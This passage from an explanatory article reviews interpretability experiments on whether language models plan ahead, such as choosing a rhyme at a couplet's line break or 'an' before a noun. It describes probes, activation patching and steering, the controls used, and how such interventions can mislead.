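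An intervention can also have no effect because a backup compensates, as when researchers silenced only one side of the mouse brain. The timing of the intervention matters too. With a decoder running live, a computer can stimulate the brain only when the decoder detects a particular plan. The same stimulation when it detects no plan then serves as a control.

### Suppressing a rabbit

The best-known test of this kind on a language model used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar and colleagues recount that researchers found features in the hidden state at the line break that represented possible endings, including *rabbit*. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its ending,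 and the new middle fits *habit* much as the original fit *rabbit*.

The researchers also injected features for *rabbit* or *green* into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, steering had an effect only at the line break. Steering at other positions serves as a control, like stimulating a neighbouring brain area, and its lack of effect makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation.

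Suppressing the *rabbit* features is the more informative test because those features were already active, whereas the researchers supplied *green* themselves. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

### From the rhyme word to the line break

Ma and Rui looked for the same mechanism in open models. On ordinary text, their probes had failed to predict words eight tokens ahead. But in the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, probes at the line break in a couplet predicted the rhyme clearly better than probes one token later. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter model.

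They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts. The first line might end in *fright* in one prompt and *fear* in the other, with "and hoped that" starting the second line in both. They ran the *fright* prompt but replaced one of its states with the corresponding state from the *fear* prompt. After a successful swap at the last word, one model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the model adopted the other prompt's rhyme when they swapped the states in all layers at once.

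| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models patched, only Gemma-3-27B depended heavily on its state at the line break. A good probe result therefore did not reliably show that the model used that state.

Swapping one layer at a time shows how Gemma-3-27B differs. In the early layers, a swap at the last word changes the rhyme, while a swap at the line break does not. Around layer 30, this reverses. The effect at the line break peaks at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). The loss of effect at the last word suggests that later layers no longer get the rhyme from there. Without that loss, one could object that the line break matters only when a researcher puts something unusual in it.

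The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. The success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so Ma and Rui rightly treated the pair as the unit of analysis. For the 67% in the table, they instead counted all 100 completions as independent, which gives a misleadingly narrow interval of 57% to 75%. Even the wider interval is rough, since resampling five pairs can't show how a sixth would behave. The contrast with the other models is so large that this uncertainty barely weakens the main finding, but the exact figure could easily change with more couplets.

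Five attention heads appear to carry the rhyme to the line break. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word, then replaced the outputs of the top few. Replacing one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

A stricter test isolated what these heads copy from the last word. The researchers ran the original prompt with only its last word's state swapped and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a normal run of the original prompt. With five heads, the rhyme changed in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the effect of swapping the whole state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The researchers selected the heads by attention instead of by their effect on the rhyme,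 which reduces the risk of circular analysis, although five was the best of several group sizes tried on the same few prompts.

Ma and Rui also replaced the state at the last word with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather. These replacements rarely, if ever, produced the other rhyme. They didn't run these two controls at the line break, where the disputed plan is. Still, a general disturbance there seems unlikely to make a model rhyme with *fear* in particular.

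It is less clear that the line break holds a plan for a word. The swap counts as a success if the line ends in any word with the right sound, so the state may contain only "rhyme with *fear*". That information would be copied from the first line, one or two tokens earlier, and the model could still choose *appear* only when it reaches the end of the line. To show that the model had already chosen a word, researchers would need to swap states between runs with the same rhyme but different endings, such as *night* and *light*, and check whether the specific word transfers with the state.

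### Does the line change to suit its new ending?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten families of rhymes and 105 first lines for each, keeping 20 lines per family for testing. To steer from one family to another, they computed

s = 1.5 × (average state for the new family − average state for the old family)

and added s to the state at a single token. Averaging over 85 lines removes most of what is peculiar to any one line. In nearly all the models, steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, which agrees with the patching results.

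Steering at the last word is weak evidence of a plan by itself, because it may only make the model treat the first line as if it ended in a different sound. Any model that rhymes should respond to that. The evidence is stronger if the words before the new rhyme also change to suit it. When steered towards *-ight*, Gemma-2-9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

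To measure how much the earlier words in a line favour its rhyme, Maar and colleagues took second lines the model had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model finish what was left. Without the first line, only the remaining words could favour a particular sound. For example, "bathed in a golden" may lead to *light* even when there is nothing to rhyme with. In every model, the new endings fell in the original rhyme family more often than other families appeared by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new family about as often as normal lines led to their own.

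Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with many features, most of them inactive at any moment. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and strengthened those for another. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. In the larger models, the words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling.

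But the changed intermediate words did not favour the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often after either line. If the words in the steered line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line. So a change in the intermediate words isn't enough to show backward planning.

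The two tests measure slightly different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and left the steering on, which together pushed the model strongly toward the new rhyme whatever the second line said. This could hide a modest advantage of the steered line. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test is more sensitive to the words themselves, but its result may depend mostly on the last two or three words. A model that chose *light* just before writing "a golden" would pass the test without having planned at the line break.

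Other evidence from both papers suggests that much of the planning happens late. In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of a line and make the model attend to the first line for the rhyme. Strengthening them early in the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens too soon. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually have a substantial effect only near its end.

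In one example, the line "And stood for years, enduring" could end with *every trick* or, when the model was steered towards *-ain*, with *sun and rain*. Without steering, the first token of the original ending scored 2.6 points higher than that of the new one, making it about 13 times as likely. Steering put the new ending 5.48 points ahead. Giving just those two heads the outputs they had under steering put it 4.61 points ahead, which reproduced 89% of the full change. The rhyme therefore affected the choice of *sun*, two words before *rain*. The researchers analysed only four couplets this way, at places where steering had a large effect, so the example shows that a model can plan backward but not how often it does.

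### Writing *an* for an accountant

The evidence for backward planning is clearer over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for *an*. The smallest models always chose *a*, while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose *an* more than 80% of the time.

Where a model had chosen the wrong article, the researchers multiplied the coming noun's features by five, which improved the results. Where it had chosen correctly, they set those features to zero, which made *an* less likely. Neither change had much effect on *a*, presumably because *a* is more common and a model can choose it without planning. As a control, the researchers changed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Removing these occasionally hurt performance, but strengthening them did not help.

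The random control shows that the effect is specific to the noun's features, and freezing the other features had already shown that most of the effect is indirect. The two controls make this one of the best-supported cases of planning in a language model, though it covers only two tokens. It also doesn't extend to Spanish. The noun there determines whether the article is *el* or *la*, but the models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them did little.

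Hanna and Ameisen also gave models the wrong article. Models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun over 80% of the time after the correct article, but at most about 40% of the time after the wrong one. The models thus wrote the planned noun in some cases where it was ungrammatical, but often wrote something else. In the task with dogs, small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb. When the larger models were given *is* where *are* was correct, they tended to continue with *1*, which made the sum wrong. A representation can therefore influence a word two tokens later without determining it.

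### Planning some code and improvising the rest

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to find plans without choosing the planned word in advance. For each token a model was about to write, they looked for features that pointed to a later token. They then suppressed those features and let the model continue. They counted a case as planning if the next token changed, at least one token in between changed, and the later token disappeared.

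Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no features met the criteria for planning. The features for *habit* affected the output only just before the model wrote the word, which the researchers call improvisation. A good rhyme is therefore no evidence of a plan, although their definition of planning would also miss a plan that leaves the next token unchanged.

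They also applied the method to 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the rest fitted neither label clearly. In one task, the model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contained *(n+2)*. Suppressing features for *2* before the first bracket made it write a different, incorrect solution that called the function again.

This criterion is weak because removing a token is easy. If suppressing a feature changes the next token for any reason, the program may continue differently and never need a *2*. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would show how often that happens. A result from the base model, the version without instruction training, is more convincing. It had features for the correct *2* but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign made it write the correct formula, which would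 be unlikely if the intervention had merely damaged the model.

The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction training improves planning that already exists, but the planned tasks may have been harder.

### Removing what the probe reads

If a model uses the direction that a probe reads, removing that direction should change its behaviour. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this on a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly refining its hidden states. The same question about probes applies to this network, even though it isn't a language model.

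The researchers' probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a square in a sudoku broke a rule. They then removed each probe's direction from the state, using the same kind of subtraction that Kunz and colleagues used to remove the motor-intent dimension. This affected the solutions about as little as removing random directions did. By contrast, wiping one of the network's two main states at every step lowered accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

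A similar problem appeared in a network that solves mazes. Probes predicted from either of the network's two states whether its answer was a valid path, with 95.7% accuracy for the first state and 92.1% for the second. Replacing the second state with one from another maze ruined roughly half of the valid paths, but replacing the first had little effect until the final step. The probes were therefore slightly more accurate on the state that mattered less before the final step.

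A random control can also weaken the case for a result that looks positive. When Rodrigues and Kang removed the 50 most active features of a sparse autoencoder, sudoku accuracy fell by 3.63 points. Removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40 points, and the difference between the two drops is well within chance. Without the control, the first drop might have been mistaken for evidence that the most active features were especially important.

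The network may still use the information that the probes decoded, because the best direction for reading a signal isn't always the direction in which the signal lies. Suppose neuron A carries a signal plus noise, s + n, and neuron B carries only the noise, n. A probe can recover s perfectly by subtracting B from A, so its direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves both neurons at s/2 + n. The probe now reads zero, but both neurons still carry half of the signal, which the network can use. Researchers should therefore train a new probe after the removal to check whether the information is gone.

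### How an intervention can mislead

Strong enough steering can make a model produce almost any word, even if its original state held nothing about that word. Suppose the logit for *green* as the ending of a line is 10 below the logit for *night*, and each unit of steering raises it by 2. After three units, *night* is still about 55 times as likely as *green*, but after seven the ratio is reversed.

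Hanna and Ameisen saw something like this when they strengthened features for particular nouns while models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put *a* or *an* before it, so they had produced the word without preparing for it. In a similar experiment with features from the couplets, steering towards *dream* sometimes produced a natural phrase such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained both the word and earlier wording changed to suit it.

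Researchers can guard against this by reporting the effect at several strengths and by steering just as hard towards an unrelated word or at a token where they expect no plan. They should also check that the text still makes sense. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features very strongly, some programs turned into strings of *the*. The rest of the program had disappeared along with the planned token, so they rightly did not count these cases as planning.

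Text that reads normally can still come from an unnatural state. In the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the old rhyme's features by −3 and the new one's by 7. These features can never be negative in normal use, so the first change creates a state that the model would not reach by itself. Patching avoids this problem because the model itself produced the inserted state. However, the inserted state may not match the surrounding text, as when a line-break state that fits *fear* follows a line that ends in *fright*. If patching doesn't change the rhyme, the model may still have stored the rhyme at the line break but given more weight to the line's last word.

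Some evidence from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B counts against that explanation. Ma and Rui could redirect the rhyme by swapping the last word's state, even in late layers. By then, the line break had already received information about the original rhyme, so it was at most a weak backup.

In Gemma-3-27B, the swap at the line break failed in about a third of cases, so the line break may not be the only route. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information passes directly from the last word to later tokens. To test this, researchers could replace the state at the line break with one from a line of prose, which calls for no rhyme. If the model still rhymed with *fright*, they could replace the last word's state as well.
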